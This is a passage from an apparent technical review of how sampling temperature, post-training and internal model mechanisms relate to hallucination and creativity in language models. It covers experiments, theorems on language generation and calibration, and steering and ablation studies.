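Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) ran a more sensitive comparison in *MemoReason*. They wrote 1,200 questions about the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles, then made ten altered copies of each article with invented names, dates and numbers. Models had to answer from the document alone and say so if the document did not contain the answer. The main purpose was to find out whether models reason better about familiar subjects, which they do, but the researchers also checked two models at three temperatures. Accuracy at the two higher temperatures is an average over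 three runs:

| Model | T | Real articles | Altered articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B Instruct | 0 | 69.7% | 66.5% |
| OLMo-3 7B Instruct | 0.5 | 69.4% | 66.0% |
| OLMo-3 7B Instruct | 1 | 68.8% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0 | 91.7% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 91.6% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 1 | 91.0% | 88.1% |

Accuracy falls at every temperature step in both models and on both kinds of article, by about one point in total. The published confidence intervals are wider, at roughly 1.5 to 2.4 points either way, but they mostly reflect which articles were in the test. The articles were the same at every temperature, so that uncertainty largely cancels out when temperatures are compared. Tighidet and colleagues do not report an interval for the change itself, but a real decline of about a point seems likely.

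A difference of one percentage point matters little to a person asking a single question, but it is a noticeable share of the errors made by a model that is right 92% of the time. Qwen3.5's error rate on the real articles rose from 8.3% to 9.0%, or about one extra error for every twelve it already made.

Extra randomness also did not appear to make the models rely less on the document and more on information from training. If it had, accuracy should have fallen faster on the altered articles, where that information doesn't help. The gap between the two kinds of article stayed at about 3 points in both models, with changes well within the margin of error.

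### False answers that survive resampling

Post-training probably explains much of this stability, because it tends to widen the gap between the scores of the leading tokens, so temperature has less effect. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the top token's lead over the second at the start of an answer. In a family of models based on Mistral-7B, the average lead grew from 1.59 points before post-training to 3.85 after training on human-style preferences. At T = 1, a lead of 1.59 makes the top token about 5 times as likely as the second, and a lead of 3.85 makes it 47 times as likely. The lead grew less in a Llama family, from 1.26 to 2.02.

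This applies to wrong answers as well as right ones. The researchers gave 22,267 trivia questions to five models before and after post-training, always with greedy decoding. They called an answer confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 95%. After post-training, the models gave 10 to 35 times as many confident wrong answers as before. Part of the increase comes from the chat format, but in three models they tested without it, confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as before post-training.

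Huang and colleagues then tested whether random sampling could dislodge these errors. They took 1,000 confident wrong answers from two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and sampled ten new answers to each question at several temperatures:

| Temperature | Mistral: same false answer | Mistral: correct answer | Qwen3: same false answer | Qwen3: correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 1.2% | 96.1% | 0.8% |
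| 0.5 | 82.6% | 3.8% | 86.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 7.1% | 72.3% | 5.9% |
| 1 | 44.1% | 12.4% | 49.5% | 10.8% |

At T = 0.7, about 70% of the samples repeated the original mistake, 6 or 7% were correct, and most of the rest were new mistakes. The repeated mistakes are learned errors, like the wrong birth year in the earlier example.

The repetition rates are oddly low given how the researchers chose the errors. If an answer has four tokens with an average probability of 95%, the whole answer should recur in about 81% of samples at T = 1 and roughly 90% at T = 0.7. The answers may have been longer, or the researchers may have used a stricter test for repetition than one matching sample. If neither is the case, the errors are even more persistent than they appear from the table.

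The experiment also started only from wrong answers, so it could not show whether a higher temperature would turn right answers wrong. In the full set of questions, Mistral gave 1,366 confident wrong answers and 4,133 confident right ones. Correcting 7.1% of the wrong answers would gain about 97, but losing 2.4% of the right ones would cancel that gain. A user who raised the temperature to avoid a model's confident errors would probably see no overall benefit.

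Only about a tenth of Mistral's errors were confident mistakes, in which the model had at least 95% confidence in its wrong answer. In the rest, changing the temperature more often changes the answer. The average error rate can still stay nearly the same, because a model that is unsure between several wrong candidates is wrong whichever one it picks.

A popular safeguard, sampling several answers and trusting the most common one, also fails against stubborn errors. Among confident answers, agreement across ten samples separated right from wrong with a ROC-AUC of 53.5% for Mistral and 51.6% for Qwen3, where guessing would give 50%. Uncertainty in the model's final probabilities predicted errors better, at 68.6% and 73.2%, but still not well enough to catch most of them.

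### Where high temperatures cause collapse

Little of this stability survives far above T = 1, as GPT-3.5's collapse on multiple-choice questions showed. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models*, by Li, Sleem and colleagues (2025), tested the upper range more widely. They gave 12 open models, most of them from 2023 and 2024, six kinds of task at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9, with top-p fixed at 0.9. For each task they measured the difference between a model's best and worst temperature, relative to its performance. These are the differences for the most sensitive model in each size group:

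| Task | 1–4 billion parameters | 6–13 billion | 40–80 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 154% | 89% | 4% |
| Following instructions | 155% | 117% | 22% |
| Causal reasoning | 146% | 49% | 19% |
| Learning from examples in the prompt | 122% | 56% | 20% |
| Translation | 192% | 163% | 77% |
| Creative writing | 187% | 155% | 82% |

A difference above 100% means that performance at the worst temperature was a small fraction of performance at the best. The small models performed far worse on every task at their worst temperature, while the large ones summarised almost as well at a temperature of 1.9 as at 0.1. The translation percentages exaggerate the effect of temperature, because even the large models were bad at the task, which was to translate English into languages such as Maltese and Khmer, and a small change in a low score is a large percentage change.

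None of the six tasks measures hallucination directly. At these temperatures the usual problem is that the text stops making sense, which is easier to notice than a wrong birth year in a fluent biography.

Creative writing improved with temperature up to a point in the medium and large models, which scored highest at T = 1.3 and lower at 1.7. The small models had already declined markedly by T = 1. The scores came from GPT-3.5, which answered yes-or-no questions about stories based on 12 plots from The New Yorker, so they are weak evidence that readers would prefer the stories written at 1.3. The larger models also did slightly better at causal reasoning at 1.3, another case in which accuracy did not require a low temperature.

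Li and colleagues report that the temperature at which performance changes sharply, which they call the "mutation temperature", rises with model size. They extended the temperature range to 4 for three models. Storing the models' numbers at higher precision did not change the pattern.

The temperature formula explains why the change is so sudden. Suppose that at each step one token is right and has a lead of 20 points over 100,000 unsuitable tokens, which all have the same score. Each unsuitable token then has a probability of $e^{-20/T}$ relative to the right one, and there are 100,000 of them:

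| Temperature | Chance of an unsuitable token | Unsuitable tokens in a 300-token answer | The same with top-p at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.6% | 1.7 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 14% | 42 | 13 |
| 2 | 82% | 246 | 240 |

Nothing visibly changes between temperatures of 0 and 1. At 1.2 a strange word appears occasionally, and by 1.5 every sentence contains several. At first, top-p sampling removes these words, because the right token alone has more than 90% of the probability, which is the threshold. Once its share falls below 90%, top-p must also include unsuitable tokens to reach the threshold, and at T = 2 it barely helps. This assumes the software applies the temperature before the top-p cut, as it usually does.

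The example also suggests why larger models can tolerate higher temperatures. If the right token led by 25 points instead of 20, the text would be no worse at T = 1.5 than it is here at 1.2. Real text degrades more easily than the table implies, because each strange token stays in the context and makes further strange tokens more likely.

This sudden drop in quality may partly explain the popular advice. Someone who raises the temperature from 0 to 2 will see the output go from sensible to nonsense, and could easily assume that the decline is gradual.

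### What developers recommend and allow

Developers have rarely explained their temperature settings. According to Renze and Guven, OpenAI's programming interface for GPT-3.5 accepted temperatures from 0 to 1 with a default of 0.7, while GPT-4's accepted 0 to 2 with a default of 1. OpenAI gave no reason for either default or for the change. Its GPT-4 technical report describes the temperatures used in some of its tests as a "best-guess".

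Renze and Guven recommend T = 0 for problem-solving. They found no gain in accuracy from it, but it makes results easier to reproduce and is well below the temperatures at which accuracy drops sharply.

Google gave the opposite advice for Gemini 3, released in November 2025. In guidance that Fan and colleagues quote, Google strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1, the setting for which it optimised the model's reasoning. It warns that lower values "may lead to unexpected behavior, such as looping or degraded performance", especially on complex mathematics.

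The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Renze and Guven's models answered multiple-choice questions with fairly short explanations, which leave little room for a loop to develop. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and Roig's results with long documents make Google's warning about loops believable. But the loops Roig found began in long prompts, not long chains of reasoning, so they support the warning only indirectly.

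Other developers no longer let users set the temperature. Fan and colleagues could not set it for any of the GPT-5 models they tested. They compared two temperatures in Claude Opus 4.5, but outside researchers cannot repeat the comparison on Opus 4.7 or Opus 5, which accept only the default. The evidence that temperature matters little therefore comes mostly from open models, along with the few closed ones that still had the setting when tested.

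## Theorems on covering every valid output without producing false ones

Experiments show how error and variety change together in particular models, but not whether a better model could have full variety and no error. Theorists have tried to settle that question by proving theorems about whether a generator that learns from examples can cover every valid output, or match the true frequency of facts, without producing falsehoods. These theorems are easy to misread as proofs of the broader claim that creativity requires hallucination.

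### A game with a secret set

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) describes the problem as a game. A "language" is any infinite set of strings, such as all true statements or all grammatical sentences. An adversary secretly picks one language from a list that both players know, then reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each one, the generator must produce a string, and it gets no feedback on whether that string is valid. The generator wins if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to the secret language and has not yet been revealed. The list can be infinite but must be countable, meaning that its languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

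Numbers can stand in for strings. Suppose that each candidate contains all the multiples of some number, plus a finite collection of arbitrary extras, and that the adversary picks the multiples of 5 plus the extras 3 and 7. No finite sample is enough to work out the rule, because every number so far could be an extra. Even so, a simple strategy wins. At step *t*, the generator produces the smallest multiple of 1 × 2 × … × *t* that is larger than everything revealed so far:

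| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed | 3 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Produced | 4 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 120 | 720 | 5,040 |
| Valid | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

From step 5 on, the product includes a factor of 5, so every output is valid. The strategy works for any secret number, and the generator never has to identify it. But it covers very little of the secret set, which has about a million members below five million. If the adversary continues in small steps, the strategy produces six of them.

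Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a winning generator exists for every countable list. Keeping the first candidate that fits the examples can fail, because no example ever contradicts a candidate that is too large. At step *t*, their method instead looks at the first *t* candidates and drops any that lack a revealed string. Of those left, it keeps each one that is a subset of all the others before it in the list. These form a nested chain, and the generator produces a string from the smallest.

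This works because the secret language has a fixed place on the list. Any earlier candidate that does not contain all of it lacks a string that the adversary must eventually reveal, which eliminates the candidate. Once all such candidates are gone, the secret language stays in the chain permanently, and every later set in the chain is a subset of it.

The generator can't determine which set in the chain is correct, so it has to keep moving to smaller sets. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the early phase, when the generator's range is too broad, to hallucination. They compare the later phase to mode collapse, in which a model produces only a narrow part of what it should. They left open whether a generator could avoid both.

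### Full coverage would identify the secret set

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, answered that question for complete coverage. In their version, the generator trains on random examples from the secret language, and every string in the language has some chance of appearing. They set two requirements, which the generator must meet with a probability that approaches one as the training data grows:

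- Consistency: it cannot produce any invalid string, or repeat a training example.
- Breadth: it can produce every valid string that was not in the training data.

A model "can produce" a string if the string has any probability above zero. It therefore violates consistency if it has even a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing one false string, and missing a single valid string counts as mode collapse.

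The theorem is that no token-by-token generator can meet both requirements if the list of candidates is "not identifiable", meaning that no method can reliably settle on the right candidate from valid examples alone. Classic results by Mark Gold and Dana Angluin show that most interesting lists are not identifiable, and neither is the list in the number game. If the secret set is all the positive integers, any finite sample also fits the set of all even numbers plus the odd numbers seen so far.

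The proof is by contradiction. If a generator met both requirements, its possible outputs and its training data together would match the secret language exactly. One could then test whether it can produce each string in turn, and pick the first candidate on the list that agrees with all the results so far. Every wrong candidate would disagree with some result, so this procedure would eventually settle on the right one. In the number game, testing odd numbers that have not appeared yet would be enough. Since no method can identify the secret language from examples, no such generator exists.

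The argument assumes that one can decide whether a generator can produce a given string. For a token-by-token model, one can do this by checking that each token has a nonzero probability given the tokens before it. Later papers, including *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), removed this assumption. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that when identification is impossible from an adversary's examples, it is also impossible from random ones. But if breadth is not required, the probability of violating consistency can fall exponentially with the number of examples.

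Allowing the generator to miss a finite number of valid strings doesn't help either, at least if its range of outputs eventually stops changing.

Generating every valid string without producing invalid ones becomes possible if the training data also includes strings labeled as invalid. The learner can pick the first candidate that agrees with every label so far. Each wrong candidate before the right one eventually conflicts with some label, so the learner finds the secret language and can generate all of it. In the number game, labeling 9 as outside the set rules out "all positive integers". Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that human feedback in post-training provides such negative examples. The comparison is loose, because the proof requires every relevant label to appear eventually, and real feedback covers a tiny sample of possible texts. Post-training has also made models' stories less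 varied in practice.

### Covering part of the language

Missing one string out of infinitely many is hardly mode collapse in the everyday sense. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, therefore replaced complete coverage with a graded measure. They put the strings of the secret language in order and define the lower density of a generator's output as

$$\liminf_{N\to\infty}\frac{\text{number of the first }N\text{ strings that the generator ever produces}}{N}$$

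This is roughly the lowest share that keeps recurring, however far along the order you go. If the secret set is the multiples of 5, a generator that produces every multiple of 10 scores one half. The factorial strategy scores zero, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general method can too.

Kleinberg and Wei found an algorithm that, for every countable list, stops producing invalid strings after a finite time and always keeps its score above a fixed positive number. In *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025), they asked how high that number could go. The answer is one half, as they recount in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026). This limit comes more from the rules of the game than from the need to avoid invalid strings. Strings that the adversary has revealed no longer count as new, and an adversary that keeps revealing the earliest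 unclaimed string can reveal about half of the valid strings before the algorithm produces them.

One weakness of the measure is that the order of the strings decides which ones count as early or important, as *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) points out. If the list of multiples of 5 had two odd multiples for every even one, the generator that covers the multiples of 10 would score a third instead of a half. Another weakness is that a generator can have a good average and still leave gaps. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* shows that valid generation forces a local form of mode collapse in the worst case.

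Density also counts everything produced over an endless run, while a finished chatbot is more like the generator at a single step. Kleinberg and Wei studied this case by requiring the algorithm to name a whole set of candidate outputs at each step and, after some point, to name only sets inside the secret language. Such an algorithm can infinitely often name sets that cover nearly all of the language. But for some lists, it must also infinitely often name sets whose share of the language shrinks toward zero.

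*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for some lists of candidates, allowing a higher rate of hallucination does not increase breadth. The paper leaves open whether it helps for other lists. The answer changes if valid strings must appear promptly and not just eventually. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) finds that generators that never hallucinate then face strong limits on breadth, and that a sparse amount of hallucination overcomes them. Whether hallucination allows more breadth therefore depends on the list of candidates and on how breadth is defined.

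### Facts that appear once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala first proved the link between hallucination and facts that appear only once in training. They consider arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch, where and when. They assume that each training document contains at most one such fact and that all these facts are true. A model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear in real text with the same probability on average.

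Suppose the training data consists of a million posts about lunches, and 200,000 of them, or 20%, contain a fact that appears in no other post. If we set aside one post at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining posts do not contain its fact. By the same reasoning, about 20% of future posts should contain facts that are absent from all the training data. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing.

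A calibrated model must therefore devote about 20% of its output to statements it has never seen. It has no way to tell which of those are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that 20% is false. With at least 99% probability over the training data, the exact bound is

$$\text{hallucination rate}\ \ge\ M-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300F}{H}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

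Here *M* is the share of training facts that appear exactly once, *F* and *H* are the numbers of true and false statements of this kind, and *n* is the number of training documents. If there are a million false statements for every true one, the last two terms are 0.03% and 0.7%. A perfectly calibrated model must then hallucinate at least 19.3% of the time. If the model's miscalibration is 5%, the bound drops to 14.3%, and if its miscalibration is above about 19%, there is no bound.

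The proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and, on average, equally common in real text. This fails, for example, when people have predictable eating habits. *Innovation* (2026) notes that without the second assumption, the basic bound becomes vacuous once the training set is larger than roughly the number of unseen statements per true fact. It also notes that facts that usually appear several times, such as book titles, and facts that follow rules, such as arithmetic, give no statistical reason to hallucinate.

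The bound is nearly as high as it could be. Kalai and Vempala describe a calibrated generator that repeats a training fact 80% of the time and picks an unseen statement at random the other 20%, so it hallucinates at most 20% of the time. A generator that only repeated training facts would never hallucinate, but its miscalibration would be about 20%. It would be less varied, but almost all the statements it no longer produced would be false. The bound therefore reflects a conflict between accuracy and matching the statistics of real text, and shows little about creativity.

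### Declining to answer

A model can also avoid error by saying it doesn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the bound to question-answering models that can abstain. The extended bound also works for birthdays, where there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one and the earlier formula gives no bound at 99% confidence. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in 100 million training examples, a calibrated model must be wrong at least 18% of the time.

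The bound does not apply to post-trained models, so it does not make hallucination inevitable. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those tools cover and output "I don't know" for everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text. It would also fail Kalavasis and colleagues' breadth requirement. Few users would mind that if the program had no way to obtain the missing answers.

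Kalai and colleagues attribute post-trained models' continued guessing to the way models are tested. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance, so even a wild guess has a better expected score. They propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question, then giving one point for a right answer and none for abstaining, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Answering then has a positive expected score only if the model's chance of being right exceeds *t*.

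With a target of 90%, the penalty for a mistake is nine points. In the earlier birth-year example, the model's best answer had an 83% chance of being right, so answering would lose about 0.7 points on average and the model should abstain. With a target of 50%, the penalty is one point and answering would gain about 0.7 on average. The person setting the target can choose between fewer errors and fewer unanswered questions without changing the temperature.

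### What follows for temperature

None of these theorems implies that raising a given model's temperature must raise its error rate. Kalavasis and colleagues' definitions do not distinguish between most temperatures. Softmax gives every token some probability, so a model that samples from its full vocabulary can produce any string, true or false. It therefore has complete breadth and fails consistency at both T = 0.1 and T = 2. Greedy decoding gives up nearly all breadth, but its one answer to a question can still be false.

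The calibration bound concerns rates, but it applies to the model's final output distribution, and changing the temperature generally changes that distribution's calibration. Two models that both satisfy the bound can respond very differently to temperature.

Suppose that, for the calibrated generator of lunch facts, unseen statements outnumber seen ones by a million to one. If we apply temperature to whole statements, for simplicity, about 20% of the output is false at T = 1, almost none at T = 0.5 and about 97.5% at T = 1.5. Each unseen statement is very improbable, so a low temperature nearly eliminates them. A high temperature makes each one more likely, and there are so many that together they make up most of the output. They play the same role as the tokens in the "unreliable tail".

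By contrast, a model that assigns all its probability to the correct birthday for 80% of people, and spreads it evenly over the calendar for the rest, is wrong about 20% of the time at every temperature. The small effects of temperature in recent chatbots look more like this case, although the calibration bound may not apply to these chatbots at all because they have been post-trained.

### A trade-off by assumption

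Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, make a much broader claim. They write that creativity and factuality are "fundamentally at odds", and express this as

$$A(\theta)+\alpha\,C(\theta)=\kappa$$

Here *A* is a model's accuracy, *C* is its creativity, θ is its parameters, α is a positive weight and κ is the model's "total capacity". If κ is fixed, any gain in creativity must reduce accuracy. But the researchers posit this equation without deriving it, so the trade-off is an assumption.

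The equation has several problems as an account of real models. Mohsin and colleagues say that a higher temperature or top-p threshold increases diversity but reduces reliability, yet the equation as written cannot describe the effect of temperature, because changing the temperature doesn't change a model's parameters. Some changes also improve both sides of the trade-off, as a looser prompt did for GPT-4o's technology proposals. An inequality with κ as an upper limit would allow such gains, but it would also need a proof.

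The researchers give the weight α two incompatible meanings. It is supposed to be the amount of accuracy a model loses for each unit of creativity, but they also say it reflects the needs of the task, with a low value for medicine and a high one for fiction. Taken literally, this would mean that a model loses less accuracy for each unit of creativity when giving medical advice than when writing a short story.

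Mohsin and colleagues' discussion of uncertainty is more convincing than their equation, which fixes the sum of accuracy and creativity. Like Chang and colleagues, they distinguish a lack of knowledge from a choice among many good continuations. They write that varied sampling in the second case can add variety "without sacrificing correctness", which contradicts the equation.

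## Changing the model itself: whether creativity and hallucination share a cause

The equation rests on Mohsin and colleagues' claim that the same mechanisms produce a model's original, engaging text and its plausible falsehoods. If they are right, methods that reduce hallucination should make a model less creative, and disabling the parts that support creativity should make it more accurate. Researchers have tried both, comparing models at the same temperatures, so differences in temperature can't explain the results.

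### Three ways to reduce hallucination

Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, tested three established methods and expected all of them to suppress creativity.

The first, Chain of Verification, makes the model check its own work:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would test the draft.
3. It answers the questions and turns the results into recommendations.
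4. It writes a final version.

If the draft gives a birth year of 1912, the model might generate the question "When was she born?", answer 1921 and correct the text. This can work because models often classify their own false claims as false when given those claims on their own, as GPT-4 did with its false factorisations. This check fails if the model gives the same wrong year both times.

DoLa, or Decoding by Contrasting Layers, changes how a model chooses each token. It finds the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the final layer's, then subtracts that layer's log-probabilities from the final layer's, which is equivalent to dividing the probabilities. If the final layer gives 1921 a probability of 50% and 1912 a probability of 40%, while the earlier layer gives them 50% and 5%, the results are 50/50 = 1 for 1921 and 40/5 = 8 for 1912, making 1912 eight times as likely. DoLa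 can therefore replace the model's first choice whether that choice was wrong or right.

The third method is retrieval. A search system finds passages relevant to the prompt and adds them to it, so the model can rely on them instead of its memory. Banerjee and colleagues added the top three passages from a collection of coding tutorials, documentation and solutions.

### What happened to creativity

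One of the two tests, NeoCoder, has 199 programming-contest problems, each with up to five banned techniques. "Convergent" creativity is the share of programs that work and use no banned techniques. "Divergent" creativity is the average share of a program's techniques that appear in none of the roughly 30 human solutions to the same problem.

In the other test, CS4, the model revises a story to satisfy between 7 and 39 constraints. The convergent score is coherence multiplied by the share of constraints met, as judged by another model. The divergent score is the product of the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences that are distinct.

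These are the approximate changes in divergent creativity, relative to the same model with no added method. The ranges cover different numbers of constraints:

| Model | Verification, code | DoLa, code | Retrieval, code | Verification, stories | DoLa, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | up to +12.5% | −2.5 to −1% | −3 to +1.5% | +5 to +8% | down to −8% |
| Llama 8B | +2 to +4% | −1 to −0.5% | −5 to 0% | +5 to +8% | −3 to −2% |
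| Mistral 7B | −3 to +2% | −2.5 to +3% | −2.5 to +2.5% | +2% | −3 to −2% |
| Qwen-Coder 7B | +2 to +4% | −1 to −0.5% | −0.5 to +1.5% | not tested | not tested |

Divergent creativity mostly rose with verification, fell slightly with DoLa and showed no consistent change with retrieval. It also fell by up to 1% with DoLa in a 70-billion-parameter Llama, which was tested only on code. Convergent creativity hardly changed with any method.

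These percentages are relative to the original score, so a 5% gain raises a score of 0.20 to 0.21. DoLa's losses on code are no bigger than the fluctuations that Banerjee and colleagues treat as no effect when they assess retrieval. The case against DoLa rests on how consistently the scores fell and on the larger drops in stories.

The bigger problem is that the researchers did not measure hallucination in these runs. The methods have reduced it elsewhere, but this experiment doesn't show how much each one improved accuracy. Retrieval may not have improved it at all. The contest problems are framed as short stories and the passages came from technical tutorials, so the researchers suspect that much of the retrieved text was irrelevant. If so, the retrieval result is weak evidence about the trade-off.

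The divergent scores are also lenient, because NeoCoder's counts unusual techniques even in programs that don't work, and the story score measures wording rather than ideas. Verification gives the model a second attempt, which may be enough to vary the text even without fact-checking. Banerjee and colleagues think the verification questions encourage exploration, but they did not isolate the cause.

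DoLa has a similar complication. It normally excludes any token less than a tenth as probable as the final layer's top choice, while the comparison runs sampled from the full vocabulary. This exclusion would reduce variety even if the contrast between layers had no effect.

The researchers' explanation is that DoLa subtracts the layers that creativity depends on. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, to predict whether it would write a divergent program. The early layers gave the best predictions. They then changed DoLa to add the predictions of the five layers most correlated with creativity and subtract those of the five least correlated. Divergent creativity rose in Llama and Qwen-Coder without a loss of convergent creativity. This is some evidence that a model can become more original without becoming less competent, but the changed method might still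 have made the models less factually accurate.

### Removing components that support creative writing

Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, started with creativity and looked for an effect on factual accuracy. They removed components from two post-trained models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, by replacing a component's output with its average value. A component was either one attention head, which carries information between tokens, or a quarter of one of the blocks that process each token separately.

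They ranked components by how much their removal reduced creativity on two story-writing tests and took the top ten in each model. They then removed these one at a time while the model answered 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 2,000 from Natural Questions. For comparison, they did the same with 200 random components.

Several of the ten raised accuracy on both sets of questions, and by much more than random removals typically did. The models were otherwise almost unharmed, with perplexity on Wikipedia text rising from 6.50 to 6.51 in Qwen and from 6.40 to 6.41 in Llama. Removing one head changed Llama's answer for the location of the solar system's largest volcano from Venus to Mars, which is correct.

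The charts show only the components that beat the random removals, so they exaggerate the typical effect, though this selection probably didn't create the effect. The paper gives sample corrections for four components in Llama and five in Qwen, presumably the ones that passed. If passing meant reaching the top 5% of random removals, four or more of ten components would pass by chance only about once in a thousand tries.

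According to the ranking, all ten components support creative writing. If removing one of the missing components did not improve accuracy, that component helps with stories without clearly making the model less accurate. The charts show the overlap between creativity and error but leave out the evidence that the two can be separated.

The random comparison also needs to use components of similar size. Four of the five Qwen components are quarters of processing blocks, which contain far more weights than a single head. Removing that many weights could reduce accuracy more, whether or not they are related to creativity.

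Some of the corrections replace answers that were already true. When asked what hobble, pencil and dirndl are types of, Qwen first answered "clothing" rather than the expected "skirt". When asked for the decade in which the New Model Army was created, it gave the year, 1645, instead of "1640s". An exact-match test counts both answers as errors, so removing a component can raise the score by making the model answer in the expected form.

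Glazer and colleagues checked that answers had not become much shorter on average, but an average can hide large changes in a few answers. If one answer in a hundred shrank from a ten-word sentence to a two-word phrase, accuracy could rise by one percentage point while the average length fell by only 0.08 words. Most of the sample corrections replace a false answer with a true one, so format is unlikely to explain all of the gain in accuracy.

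### Steering toward and away from creativity

The second experiment changed the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Glazer and colleagues took 50 sets of three words, such as "petrol, diesel, pump". For each set, they used one prompt to request a straightforward story and another to request a creative story that avoided the obvious plot, which in this example was filling up at a petrol station.

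They averaged the activations over each story and subtracted the straightforward average from the creative one. The result is a list of numbers, or vector, that points from ordinary toward creative writing. To steer a model, they added a multiple α of this vector to the activations at one layer for every token the model produced:

$$\tilde h_t=h_t+\alpha v$$

Here $h_t$ is the original activation at token *t* and *v* is the vector. A positive α steers toward creativity and a negative one steers away from it. "Surprise" is an automatic score for how far the meaning shifts from one sentence of a story to the next:

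| α | Llama: quiz accuracy | Llama: surprise | Qwen: quiz accuracy | Qwen: surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 54.2% | 0.039 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
| −1 | 51.1% | 0.047 | 49.5% | 0.072 |
| 0 | 50.2% | 0.051 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| +1 | 46.2% | 0.053 | 37.5% | 0.078 |
| +2 | 44.0% | 0.057 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

Steering toward creativity lowered accuracy and steering away from it raised accuracy, as we would expect if creativity and hallucination shared a mechanism. The gains are stronger evidence than the losses, because adding almost any large vector could confuse a model and lower its quiz score, but reversing a vector that only caused confusion would not raise the score. The gain is steadier in Qwen than in Llama. Llama's accuracy at α = −1.5 was 50.2%, the same as without steering, so its four-point gain depends on the single setting of α = −2.

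Steering with positive α cost Qwen a lot of accuracy and barely made its stories more surprising. At α = +1, its accuracy fell by 7.5 points and surprise didn't rise. At +2, accuracy fell by 11 points and surprise rose by 5%. The paper's main chart rescales both measures to run from 0 to 1, which makes the loss and the gain look much closer in size. Part of the lost accuracy may be due to general disruption from steering, and steering the quiz answers along an unrelated direction would have shown how much.

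In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) found a similar drawback when they changed the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They ran six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on pairs of prompts such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise". They then strengthened the weights that mattered for the creative prompts but not for the others.

A group of 720 people rated the changed models' suggestions for unusual uses of objects as more original, by about 0.36 standard deviations, but less useful. One suggestion was to turn a book into a giant marimba by hollowing out the pages and gluing in strips of wood. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by 3.1 points on average.

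Schapiro and colleagues tried to protect accuracy by not changing the weights they had scored as important for sample MMLU questions. This roughly halved the number of weights they changed, yet accuracy fell by a further 0.7 points. They conclude that creative and factual abilities are entangled in the weights. Another possibility, which they acknowledge, is that their importance score failed to identify the weights that factual answers depend on, since leaving those unchanged should have helped. They also chose settings that produced strong creativity gains, and milder settings might have reduced accuracy less.

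### Two directions that nearly line up

Glazer and colleagues used 500 TriviaQA questions to build a second vector, which points from the average activations for correct answers to the average for wrong ones. They compared it with the creativity vector using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors pointing opposite ways. The similarity was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama, which is surprisingly high given that one vector came from short stories and the other from quiz answers.

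As a control, they made a vector for positive versus negative film reviews. They describe its similarity to the creativity and hallucination vectors as near zero or negative, but it was near zero only in Llama (−0.07 for creativity and −0.13 for hallucination). In Qwen the values were −0.46 and −0.39, so supposedly unrelated directions can overlap a good deal in this model. Sentiment still explains little of the main result, because removing its component from both Qwen vectors would lower their similarity to each other only from 0.74 to about 0.69.

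High similarity between two directions does not alone establish a shared mechanism. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.75 between the directions for "calm" and "dependable", and 0.64 between those for "outgoing" and "careless", and attributes these to associations and stereotypes in the training text. Creativity and error could be linked in the same way, because the training text includes a lot of fiction, where inventive writing and untrue statements occur together.

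One can test whether creativity and hallucination are separable by removing the part their directions share and steering with what remains. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) does this with three directions for different aspects of empathy, but Glazer and colleagues report no such test. With cosines of 0.74 and 0.69, about 70% of the creativity vector's length would remain after removing the hallucination direction. If steering with the remainder still made stories more surprising without changing quiz answers, the two would be separable.

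### Departing from the likeliest answer

The shared direction may just represent avoiding the most likely answer, since the creative prompts explicitly ruled out the obvious story and the ordinary ones did not. Avoiding the obvious can improve a story, but it tends to hurt accuracy on a quiz, where the obvious answer is often right.

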